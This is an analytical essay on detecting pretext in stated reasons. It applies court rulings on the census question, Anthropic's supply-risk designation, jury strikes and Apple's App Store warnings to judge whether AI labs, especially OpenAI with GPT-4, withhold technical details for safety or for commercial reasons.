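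The judges' questions at the May hearing help explain the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, while Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both judges suggested that unpredictable technology from a supplier the department did not trust was reason enough for the label. Lin had dismissed the same concern because every AI model is hard to inspect, so that difficulty could not explain why the department had singled out Anthropic.

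The two courts applied different statutes, and evidence that could support a decision may not be what motivated it. But this does not fully reconcile the rulings. Anthropic had also argued in Washington that the designation was retaliation for its speech, and the majority there rejected its constitutional case. Both courts also reviewed much the same justification, because the department relied largely on Michael's memo in each case. Lin's analysis is still a useful example of how to infer pretext, but the finding is contested.

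On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in November. The government's appeal against Lin's March ruling had been on hold until the Washington court decided, and The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government also planned to appeal against her August judgment. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, criticises the Washington ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

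### The subpoenas to the Federal Reserve

Another finding of pretext from March 2026 depended as much on missing evidence as on hostile remarks. Federal prosecutors had served two grand jury subpoenas on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They wanted records about the renovation of its buildings and what its chair, Jerome Powell, had told Congress about it. The board said the investigation was part of a campaign to force it to lower interest rates.

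The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas* describes each side's case. The board could point to the President's repeated public attacks on Powell, his threats over interest rates, and the timing of the subpoenas. The prosecutors said they had a legitimate suspicion, and later gave a detailed timeline of how the investigation developed. Chief Judge James Boasberg found that the subpoenas had an improper purpose and quashed them, so the board did not have to comply. On 3 April he refused to reconsider. He quoted a post in which the President had called Powell "a loser", and said the prosecutors had produced no credible evidence of a crime.

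The President has power over the prosecutors, and his remarks show that he wanted to put pressure on Powell, but they don't show that the prosecutors issued the subpoenas for that reason. The President would probably have insulted Powell just as often if the prosecutors had come across a real crime. The inference is much stronger because the prosecutors failed to support their own explanation. They knew what had made them suspicious, and although grand jury investigations are secret, a judge can read sensitive evidence in private.

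When a safety team decides what a lab withholds, a chief executive's public complaints about copying don't by themselves show the team's reasons. They are strong evidence of pretext only if the executive influenced the team or the team can't produce the safety analysis it says it relied on.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

These cases and *Arlington Heights* suggest six signs of pretext. Honest organisations can show any of them, so the table gives an innocent explanation for each and a way to test it.

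| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: the decision came before the reason | Ross wanted the question long before anyone mentioned voting rights | Leaders often arrive with a policy, or see a danger before anyone has analysed it | Whether the reason ever affected the details of the decision |
| Timing: the decision closely followed an event that gave the organisation another motive | The President banned Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal | The event revealed a real danger, or a deadline happened to fall then | Whether the organisation had already set the date |
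| Shifting reasons | Michael stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut Claude off | Somebody corrected a mistake, learned a new fact or answered a more specific question | Whether documents from before the challenge contain the new reason |
| Departures from procedure | The official negotiating with Anthropic also wrote the risk assessment | There was an emergency or a reorganisation, or nobody follows the rule | How the organisation made similar decisions around the same time |
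| Refusal of alternatives | The Justice Department would not discuss other sources of data | Staff had already tested the alternative, or it cost too much | Whether anybody examined the alternative before rejecting it |
| Candid remarks | The Commerce official's search for a rationale | The speaker was joking, angry or not involved in the decision | What part the speaker played, and whether the decision document contains the same idea |

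In Anthropic's case, the one-day gap between Amodei's public refusal and the action against the company is weak evidence of pretext. Two days before the refusal, Hegseth had set a deadline of 27 February, so some action on that date was likely even if Amodei had refused in private. Lin's better argument from timing was that nobody in the department had discussed a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. That could also have an innocent explanation, because the negotiations were reaching a deadlock at about the time the press took an interest.

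Several signs of pretext can also have a single cause. The department's haste could explain the thin record, the risk assessment by the wrong official and the failure to discuss milder measures, so an outsider who counts these as three independent signs will overstate the case. A better first question is whether the haste had an innocent explanation. The department claimed the danger was urgent, but that does not convincingly explain the haste, because it allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems.

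A well-advised organisation can avoid candid remarks about its motives and follow every procedure, so a clean record is only weak evidence of sincerity. Evidence that somebody tested a milder measure before the decision is harder to fake, because the test should leave dated results and people who remember running it.

Young companies also keep disorganised records for innocent reasons. A departure from procedure suggests pretext only if the organisation had a settled procedure, and a fast-growing lab may have written its first release policy just a month before the decision. An outsider should compare the decision with the lab's other decisions, not with the procedures expected of a government department.

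### Should judges look for pretext at all?

In the census case, Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Supreme Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He argued that Ross could have wanted the question from the beginning and still believed that it would help to enforce voting rights. He thought the majority had abandoned the courts' normal presumption that officials act properly. He warned that a suspicious judge could make the facts of almost any major decision look like a conspiracy, and that political opponents would now have good reason to present them that way.

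Scholars disagree about the ruling too. Ronald Cass, a former law school dean, criticised it in *The Umpire Strikes Back* (2021) for expanding judges' discretion over the agencies they review. The law professor Jennifer Nou viewed its value more favourably in *A place for pretext in administrative law?* (2019).

The best argument against the ruling starts from the majority's own finding that the evidence could support Ross's decision. If a decision is lawful and reasonable, sending it back because the official was not candid about the reasons may only produce a better memo for the same decision. In the *Chenery* litigation, the SEC got the result it wanted on its second attempt. Officials might also respond by writing less down, which would make later decisions harder to check.

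The outcome of the census case counts against the first part of this argument. The administration dropped the question without ever offering a new explanation it was prepared to defend in court. The demand for a genuine reason therefore had an effect, although the printing deadline makes it hard to tell how much. Some motives cannot be defended publicly, even when a respectable argument for the same decision exists.

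Thomas's fear of a flood of pretext claims is harder to assess. In *Biden v. Texas*, the Supreme Court treated the census case as exceptional and refused to infer bad faith merely because an agency had a preference. Yet trial judges found pretext in both the Anthropic and Federal Reserve cases in March 2026. The President's public hostility towards the targets may explain those rulings better than a general eagerness among judges to investigate motives. The concern that officials will leave fewer records is plausible, but these cases do not show how often that happens.

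The strongest argument for pretext review is that a false reason leads people to examine the wrong thing. Census officials spent months comparing ways to produce voting-rights data, although better data was apparently not Ross's goal. If a lab falsely says it withholds a method because of biological weapons, researchers may spend months studying that danger while nobody examines the lab's treatment of competitors. Even people who agree with the secrecy have an interest in knowing its purpose.

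This argument shows that false reasons do harm, but not that judges can reliably detect them. The Anthropic rulings give reason for caution, since experienced judges disagreed about much the same justification. The argument also relies on a duty to give reasons, which private labs mostly do not have. It is most convincing when a mistake would do little harm. If an organisation's first explanation was honest, asking for another does little damage, but publicly accusing it of lying can do a great deal.

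Legal realists would explain these rulings by how judges behave as well as by what the doctrine requires. On their account, judges turn to pretext when a decision troubles them and the ordinary rules give them no other way to stop it. The census case fits this well, because Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, rejected every other challenge to the citizenship question. The account would also explain why courts so rarely find pretext in routine decisions, even though the files for those decisions presumably contain many awkward emails too.

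A cruder version of this explanation, that judges side with the party of the president who appointed them, fits less well. Roberts, a Republican appointee, ruled against a Republican administration. In the Washington case over Anthropic, two judges appointed by President Trump sided with his administration, but Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, dissented. She had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

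The evidence is still useful even if the realist account is right. A judge's sympathies may affect how much proof they demand, but not the date on a memo or whether anyone tested an alternative. Outsiders have sympathies too, particularly if they already distrust a lab or compete with it. They can guard against this by writing down, before they open the files, what they would expect to find if the safety reason were sincere. They can also give the files to someone who tends to trust the lab and see which inferences that person accepts.

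## Undisclosed technical details: reconstructing a lab's decision

Courts found the signs of pretext in the census and Anthropic cases after opening officials' files. Outsiders rarely see that much of an AI lab's thinking, but they can see more of OpenAI's than of most labs'. OpenAI initially promised to publish its work and now says little about how it builds its main models. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, has also made many of its early emails public.

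### The decisions in order

The table lists the main occasions on which OpenAI or its founders explained how much they would share.

| Date | What OpenAI shared or withheld | Reason, and who heard it | Commercial event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, founding statement | Encouraged researchers to publish; promised to share patents | The public: AI should benefit everyone | None; OpenAI was a non-profit without a product |
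| January 2016, emails | Withheld nothing yet, but expected to share less later | Fellow founders: publication could help someone build unsafe AI | Competition with Google for researchers |
| April 2018, charter | Expected to publish less | The public: "safety and security concerns" | Talks about a for-profit company, which followed in March 2019 |
| May to September 2020, GPT-3 | Withheld the weights; published most technical details | Developers: revenue, running costs and control of misuse | Paid access in June; exclusive licence to Microsoft in September |
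| March 2023, GPT-4 report | Withheld size, architecture, hardware, computing budget, data and training method | Readers of the report: competition and safety | Large Microsoft investment in January; paid ChatGPT subscriptions in February |
| March 2024, reply to Musk | Announced no new secrecy | The public: the mission never required open-sourcing the most powerful AI | Musk's lawsuit |
| 2025, questionnaire on the model o3 | Withheld nearly everything about how it built the model | Researchers: no reason given | A $40 billion funding round shortly before o3's release |

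OpenAI's secrecy about weights dates to GPT-3, but the sharp break in its disclosure of technical details came with GPT-4. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates secrecy about both weights and training to GPT-3. However, the GPT-3 paper gave the number of parameters (175 billion), described the architecture, reported the computing used and listed the data sources, though it identified two large collections of books only as Books1 and Books2. In 2022 OpenAI also explained in detail how it had used human ratings to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

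### Before there was anything to sell

OpenAI's founders discussed limits on openness before they announced the organization. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The proposal appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from the lawsuit and OpenAI's posts. The founding statement three weeks later encouraged publication and did not mention such a rule.

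In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. He argued that if AI suddenly improved very fast and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous builder with enough computers. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". In March Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a similar answer for a magazine's fact-checker, and Musk approved it.

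The order of events is almost the reverse of the census case, where Ross wanted the citizenship question long before anyone mentioned voting rights. OpenAI's founders had a safety reason for secrecy seven years before the GPT-4 report, well before they had a product to protect, so it is hard to argue that they invented it afterwards. But that reason, even if sincere, may not be why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details. Sutskever was worried about a sudden leap to extremely powerful AI, and GPT-4 was not such a leap.

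The emails cast more doubt on the reasons for openness. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk had said that the whole point of the founding announcement was to attract talent. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing". He was explaining why OpenAI had few conference papers, and it still released code and blog posts, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the promise of 2015. If openness was partly a way to hire people, OpenAI had less reason to publish once it could attract them in other ways, regardless of any safety concerns.

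When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had accepted the plan to become less open. The main text of the post cut the quotation just before the remark about recruitment and marked the cut with an ellipsis and a note. Anyone recording OpenAI's reasons should therefore copy them from the email itself, although the cut is not evidence of concealment.

Rivalry with Google appears in the emails from the start, and in January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, used it as an argument against open research. He told Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and that by publishing its research it might be "making things worse" and helping Google for free. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever the next day. About two months later, OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, without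 mentioning rivals. This is the best evidence in the timeline that OpenAI left a commercial motive out of a public statement, but it is weak, because Karpathy no longer worked there and the released emails do not show that Brockman or Sutskever agreed with him on this point.

The founders also saw competition with Google as a safety issue. When Altman first suggested the project to Musk in 2015, he argued that someone other than Google should build powerful AI first. Musk later wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, won. To people who believed this, keeping a method from Google could both make the world safer and help their own organisation. An email about beating Google therefore does not show whether its author was thinking of safety or of the organisation's advantage.

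### The reasons given in 2020 and 2023

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, it gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself. The first was commercial, that the revenue would pay for research. OpenAI also said that few people could afford to run so large a model, and that it could cut off misuse more easily if it kept control. Three months later, it granted Microsoft an exclusive licence.

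The GPT-4 report gave no further details of the architecture, hardware, computing, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The next day Sutskever told *The Verge* that many companies wanted to do what OpenAI had done, and that safety was not yet as salient a reason for withholding details as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely. Björkegren quotes his prediction that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

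Sutskever's remark largely supports OpenAI's public explanation, whereas candid remarks usually count against an organisation because they contradict what it has said publicly. He was the chief scientist, he had no obvious reason to play down safety, and he was speaking to a journalist about a motive that the report had already named. Critics at the time mostly objected to the secrecy itself. Stanford HAI complained in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023) that OpenAI "has clearly stated that it will not be transparent".

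Sutskever ranked safety below competition as a reason for withholding the details, but it was still a reason, so on this evidence it was not a pretext. It would do badly under the same-decision test, though, because his ranking suggests that OpenAI might have published a good deal more in March 2023 if safety had been its only concern. Anyone who cites the GPT-4 report as an example of a lab sacrificing commercial interests for safety has misread it.

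A lab that has admitted a motive for secrecy may still omit it from later explanations. OpenAI's 2024 reply to Musk did not mention competition as a reason for secrecy, but the company was answering a question about what the founders had agreed. Six months later, it named competitive advantage again when it hid o1's reasoning traces. Its explanations for withholding technical details became shorter over time. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* contains the company's answers to a questionnaire about o3, a model it released in April 2025. OpenAI answered 28 of the 34 questions about how it built the model with "Not disclosed" and gave no reason. The form did not ask for reasons, although some other companies volunteered them.

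OpenAI therefore mostly stopped explaining why it withheld technical details, rather than dropping competition as a reason and keeping safety as the respectable one. This is less useful to outsiders than the 2023 report, but it does not mislead them.

### Money and danger both follow capability

OpenAI became more secretive as its models became more profitable. Björkegren reports that observers noticed this pattern across the industry and pointed out that a company can capture more of a model's value by keeping the model secret. OpenAI released its first GPT model openly, when it had nothing to sell. It published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, which it released six weeks after it began selling ChatGPT subscriptions.

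A more capable model is usually both more valuable and more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that advances in AI's scientific abilities increased concern about biological weapons, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. If capability increases both commercial value and danger, secrecy will rise with both, whichever one causes it. The timing of each decision also does little to show which one did, because companies normally describe a new model on the day they start selling it.

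Outsiders can learn more from cases where a lab had a commercial reason for secrecy without a safety reason, or the reverse. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI sold access to the model and still published its technical details, so revenue alone was not enough to make OpenAI hide its methods in 2020. By 2022, Meta had used much of the published design to build a similar model of the same size, which it offered to researchers. This gave OpenAI a stronger commercial reason to stop publishing and also a safety reason, since it had no control over how Meta's model was used.

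Other companies provide clearer examples. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, awards points for 34 kinds of information about how a company built its flagship model. Midjourney, whose image generator poses little of the catastrophic risk that labs cite, scored zero. The French company Mistral also scored zero, down from 15 points on similar questions a year earlier. Between the two assessments, its flagship changed from a downloadable model to a closed one that was not among the most capable of its day. By contrast, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, and described its architecture, hardware and training time.

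These cases suggest that commercial motives can produce this kind of secrecy even when a model poses little danger, and that a lab with a powerful model can still publish its methods. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose motives may differ. The index team also had to compile the Midjourney and Mistral reports itself, and such reports tended to score lower. Commercial motives don't always lead to secrecy. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, were among the most open companies, perhaps because business customers want to know what they are buying.

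OpenAI's report on GPT-4 discusses the danger that a release could speed up a race between labs and lower safety standards. Before the release, OpenAI asked forecasters how to reduce that danger, and they suggested waiting another six months and launching more quietly. Keeping technical details from rivals would serve the same aim and also protect revenue, whereas a delay would cost revenue. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI added the extra six months. This counts somewhat against safety as the main motive for secrecy, but OpenAI had already spent about eight months on safety research and testing before the launch, which was also expensive.

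### What each detail would give away

"Technical details" is too broad a category to test because it covers items as different as parameter count and training method, both of which OpenAI withholds. The table lists each item separately, with the number of companies that published it according to the 2025 index.

| Item | Danger that publication could create | Companies that publish it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
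| Parameter count | Slight by itself; it indicates the scale that a copy would need | 6 |
| Architecture in detail | It could help a well-funded group build a similar model | 5, all of which release their weights |
| Data sources | Someone could plant harmful text where the lab collects its data | Only 3 disclose more than half of what the index asks about acquiring data |
| Computing budget | Slight; it shows roughly what a copy would cost | 2 |
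| Training method | The most serious: it could help others reproduce the abilities or undo the safeguards | About half describe the stages of training; 1 releases the code |

OpenAI earned one of the 34 points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. On size and architecture, the comparison with rivals is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it appears, because five of the six companies that disclose a parameter count also release their weights, so anyone can count the parameters. Of the eight companies with closed flagships, only Writer discloses its model's size. OpenAI departed from its own earlier practice by withholding these details in 2023, but by 2025 most closed labs were withholding them too.

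There is a reasonable safety argument for keeping the training method secret. The argument for withholding the parameter count and computing budget depends on combining them with other facts. Wan and colleagues quote Google's explanation that computing figures, together with parameters, architecture and a summary of the data, could help rivals and "bad actors" work out its approach. Facts that are harmless separately can be useful together, so this is a reasonable argument against publishing all of them. But a lab could publish its computing budget and keep the architecture secret, and Google does not explain why that would be dangerous.

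It also matters who could use the information. Anyone with a suitable computer can misuse stolen weights, but in 2023 a recipe for GPT-4 was useful mainly to people who could afford to follow it, mostly OpenAI's competitors and some governments. Altman said that training the model had cost more than $100 million. Both the safety reason and the commercial reason were therefore reasons to withhold the recipe from nearly the same people, so an outsider cannot tell which one motivated OpenAI by asking whom the secrecy kept out. As computing gets cheaper, more people can misuse an old recipe.

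Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies, but it gave commercial reasons rather than safety ones for withholding much of this material. Wan and colleagues found that for 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. A rival's motives don't establish OpenAI's, but a lab evidently does not need a safety reason to keep such details secret.

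Legal liability, a motive that the GPT-4 report did not mention, explains secrecy about data sources better than the safety reason Google gives. Google says that publishing its sources could help people poison its training data. That is a real risk for websites that a lab will visit again, but a much smaller one for a collection that the lab has already finished and stored. In June 2023, two authors sued OpenAI and cited Books1 and Books2 in the GPT-3 paper as signs that OpenAI had trained on pirated books. The GPT-4 report came out three months before that suit, but programmers had already sued OpenAI over its use of their code. If OpenAI had an undisclosed reason for withholding technical details, legal liability is the most likely one. Outsiders may never confirm it, because the best evidence would probably be legal advice, which is privileged.

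Some gaps fit none of these motives. In 2024 OpenAI told the index that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing, but in 2025 it declined to name a supplier. Microsoft's role was already widely known, so withholding the name can hardly have protected the public or hindered a competitor. Perhaps OpenAI's contracts had changed, or the person filling in the form was being cautious. OpenAI's total score fell from 49 to 35 that year, but the index also replaced more than half its questions, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI's motives changed.

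### What the lawsuit left open

Musk's lawsuit might have produced a finding on some of this. His complaint called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The case went to trial in 2026, and on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026). The jury was advisory (Michigan Public, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

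The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, which is a separate question from why it withheld GPT-4's details. Musk resigned from OpenAI's leadership in February 2018, so his correspondence from inside the organisation ends five years before the decision to withhold those details. Both sides also had reasons to publicise the emails that helped them.

The timeline suggests that OpenAI had mixed motives in 2023 and that competition was the stronger one. The safety reason predated 2023 and was probably sincere, but it explains why OpenAI withheld the training method much better than it explains the secrecy about the parameter count and computing budget. The evidence does not show that safety was a pretext, though OpenAI's explanation may have been incomplete if fear of copyright claims also influenced the decision.

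The document most likely to settle the matter would be a draft of the GPT-4 report from before OpenAI removed the technical details, with the staff's comments on each cut. The safety reason would look much stronger if safety researchers had explained there why disclosing the architecture or the computing budget was dangerous, but it would look like an afterthought if staff had mentioned only rivals. In the published report, OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A list of those parties and their advice would be the next best evidence.

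## Comparing how a company treats similar risks

Outsiders may never see the draft that would explain what OpenAI cut from its GPT-4 report, but they can still compare how a lab handles similar risks. If it withholds one thing because of a danger and publishes another that is just as dangerous, the danger alone doesn't explain the secrecy. American courts have developed this reasoning most fully in disputes over how prosecutors choose juries.

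### Jurors struck and jurors kept

In an American criminal trial, each side may reject a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), prosecutors may not use these "peremptory strikes" to exclude people because of their race. If a defendant shows signs of this, the prosecutor has to give a non-racial reason for each strike, and the judge decides whether it is the real one. Prosecutors can easily invent such reasons by citing a juror's age, job or manner, so judges check whether the prosecutor kept white jurors to whom the same reason applied.

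The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) concerned a murder trial in which Dallas prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 qualified Black prospective jurors. One of those struck, Billy Jean Fields, strongly supported the death penalty. The prosecutors said Fields would not vote for it if the defendant could be rehabilitated. They had misdescribed his answer, and they had kept white jurors who expressed more doubt on the same point. When the defence objected, the prosecutors cited a criminal conviction of Fields's brother, though they had shown little interest in it when questioning him. The Court ruled for the defendant.

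The prosecutor in the Georgia case *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) told the trial judge that striking a Black juror, Marilyn Garrett, was a last-minute decision. But the prosecution's file, which came to light after the trial, included her on a list of "definite NO's", according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The prosecutor also called Garrett too young at 34 but accepted a white juror of 21. Chief Justice Roberts relied on comparisons like this one, together with the shifting explanations and the focus on race in the file, according to the ABA Journal's *Juror strikes in capital murder case were based on race, SCOTUS rules*.

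The most detailed comparison is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for the same four murders. In the first four trials, prosecutors tried to strike all 36 Black prospective jurors they had the chance to strike. No record exists of the prospective jurors' race in the fifth trial. In the sixth, prosecutors struck five of six, bringing the total to 41 of 42. They asked those five a total of 145 questions, and asked the 11 white jurors who were seated a total of 12.

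The prosecutors said they had struck one of the five, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. Wright had some connection to 34 people in the case, but this was a small town. Three white jurors whom the prosecutors accepted knew 31, 27 and 18 of the people involved, and the prosecutors didn't ask any of these jurors individual follow-up questions about those connections. They would presumably have asked if such connections had really worried them.

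The unequal questioning also affected the evidence available for comparison, because a prosecutor who questions only Black jurors closely will find excuses to strike them and leave little on the record about the white jurors. The Court said that unequal questioning would not prove discrimination by itself. It reversed Flowers's conviction based on all of its main findings together, without deciding whether any one of them would have been enough for reversal. Mississippi dropped the charges in 2020.

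### How close a comparator must be

A comparator is a similar case that the same decision-maker treated differently. If the stated reason was present in both cases, it wasn't enough to produce the decision. Something else must have made the difference, perhaps an improper motive or a second legitimate reason that nobody mentioned.

Judges disagree about how similar the two cases have to be. In *Miller-El*, the majority did not require an identical white juror, because no two people are identical and such a rule would make discrimination impossible to prove. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that a juror is comparable only if all of the prosecution's reasons apply to them, not just one. He also dissented in *Flowers*, where he pointed out that Wright differed from the white jurors in other ways, such as having once been sued over a debt by the store where the murders took place.

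Thomas has a point about decisions based on a combination of reasons. A prosecutor might accept a juror who knows several witnesses and another who once owed the store money, but sincerely object to someone with both connections. Yet if a comparator had to match every reason, a careful lawyer could defeat any comparison by giving enough reasons. A workable compromise is to match the cases on the reason the decision-maker stressed most, then check whether anyone showed an interest in the remaining differences at the time. The store's lawsuit against Wright was 13 years old and she had paid off the debt, and the prosecutors did not explain how the lawsuit could affect her judgment.

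Employment law also considers who made each decision. In *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago said that two workers are usually comparable if they had the same supervisor, were subject to the same standards and behaved similarly, but it warned against applying this test mechanically. By the same reasoning, two decisions by one AI lab's release committee in the same year are better evidence than decisions by two different labs.

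### Apple's security warnings

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its App Store rules. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. Apple normally took 30 per cent of digital purchases made through its own payment system. In January 2024 it allowed the links, but charged 27 per cent on the resulting purchases and restricted how the links looked, where they appeared and what information they carried. Apple defended several of the restrictions on security and privacy grounds.

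In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and found these justifications pretextual. Apple (2026) reprinted her ruling with its petition to the Supreme Court. For two of her findings, she compared how Apple treated similar risks. Anyone who followed a payment link saw a full-screen warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. But Apple required no warning when apps that sold physical goods, on which it takes no commission, sent users to an outside payment service. Apple also banned "dynamic" payment links, which can carry details about the user to a website, citing a risk to privacy, but allowed dynamic links for every other purpose.

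Apple handles refunds and subscriptions for digital purchases but not physical ones, so a buyer who leaves the app to buy digital goods loses that help and might reasonably want to be told. This difference would justify a notice about refunds, but not a security warning that buyers of physical goods never see. The restrictions followed Apple's revenue much more closely than any danger to users.

Apple's internal documents supported that conclusion. One designer had suggested the words "external website" because the phrase "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Another thought naming the developer instead of the app would make the screen "even worse". Tim Cook, the chief executive, asked for the sentence about privacy and security. The first designer testified that in his profession "scary" just means attracting attention, but the judge didn't believe him. Apple had also estimated how many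 customers would have to abandon a purchase before the links stopped being worthwhile for developers.

Apple had said that it kept links off the pages where people buy things partly to protect buyers from fraud. Gonzalez Rogers found no document from the time that mentioned this concern, and Apple reviewed every link before approving it, wherever it would appear. She got most of this evidence only because the first hearings, in May 2024, had made her suspicious enough to order Apple to hand over its documents. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them but later withdrew or lost most of those claims.

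A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Apple in December 2025 and saw no clear error in the finding of pretext. But it reversed the part of the penalty that permanently banned any commission on linked purchases. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that no judge on that court asked for a vote on rehearing the case. In May 2026 Justice Kagan refused to suspend the ruling while Apple appealed, according to The Next Web (2026).

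The U.S. Supreme Court then agreed, in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026), to decide only whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the conduct in dispute. Argument is set for 11 January 2027. Apple could win without the justices reconsidering why it designed the warnings as it did.

### A security reason that survived

The same judge had accepted Apple's security reason for a different rule, which required people to install iPhone apps only through the App Store. Epic challenged that rule too, mainly by comparing the iPhone with the Mac, where Apple lets owners install software from elsewhere after an automated scan. Gonzalez Rogers thought an Apple executive had exaggerated the Mac's problems with malicious software. But she found that Apple's staff, who look at each iPhone app before it goes on sale, helped stop scams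 that trick people into giving away information or money. Automated scans are bad at catching those scams. An appeals court agreed in 2023 that security was a legitimate justification, and that Epic had not proved that a less restrictive system would work as well.

Apple also made money from this rule, so a restriction can be profitable and still have a genuine security purpose. The comparison with the Mac failed because the two systems differed in human review, which was directly relevant to the danger Apple had described. Apple could not show a similar difference between payment links and other links. The two rulings show why outsiders should test a company's security claims one restriction at a time.

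### LinkedIn, Facebook and the privacy of users

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs ended less conclusively. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of it to employers, including predictions of which staff were likely to leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing its members' privacy among other reasons. The privacy concern had some substance, because someone looking for a new job might not want their employer to hear about every change to their profile, and more than 50 million members had chosen not to broadcast such changes.

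But LinkedIn's own product for recruiters let customers follow people and receive alerts when they edited their profiles, without those people knowing. LinkedIn was also planning to sell employers an analysis of its members' skills, similar to one of hiQ's products. LinkedIn staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, so the company knew about hiQ's business well before it objected. In August 2017 a judge ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ continue for the time being, and saw serious questions about whether LinkedIn was trying to shut out a competitor.

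An appeals court upheld that order in 2019 and again in 2022, but hiQ eventually lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The next month hiQ, whose business had largely collapsed by then, accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop copying profiles and delete those it had. LinkedIn's motive never went to trial, so the evidence that privacy was a pretext is only suggestive. LinkedIn could also argue that its own alerts were different, because it could change or withdraw them if members complained but could not control the copies hiQ had already made.

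The dispute closest to the situation of AI researchers began at New York University, where Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory, a project that studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the ads each volunteer saw and information about why Facebook had shown them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it was protecting people's privacy in line with the programme required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

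Two days later Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, corrected this in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Levine wrote that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext for other aims. Facebook then conceded that the order had not required it to disable these accounts, but maintained that this was required by its own privacy rules, which the order obliged it to have.

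Levine's letter showed that Facebook had a choice but did not establish its motive. The researchers had published findings that embarrassed Facebook, including that it had failed to label many political ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. But the FTC had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 after an academic's app gathered data on millions of people for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and a company with that history might be too strict with researchers in good faith. When a lab says the law compels it to keep something secret, outsiders should ask the regulator to confirm this, since the answer may take only days.

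### Five comparisons for an AI lab

An outsider can make five similar comparisons for an AI lab. In each, the two cases should pose about the same danger but affect the lab's interests differently.

| Comparison | Result that suggests pretext | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers and partners against independent researchers | Customers get the material and researchers with equal safeguards do not | Customers sign contracts and face penalties; each new reader costs staff time |
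| Flattering against embarrassing results | The lab cites danger only when the result is bad for it | Bad results more often describe a weakness that somebody could exploit |
| Dangerous against harmless subjects | The lab withholds about as much on harmless subjects | A blanket rule is cheaper than case-by-case review |
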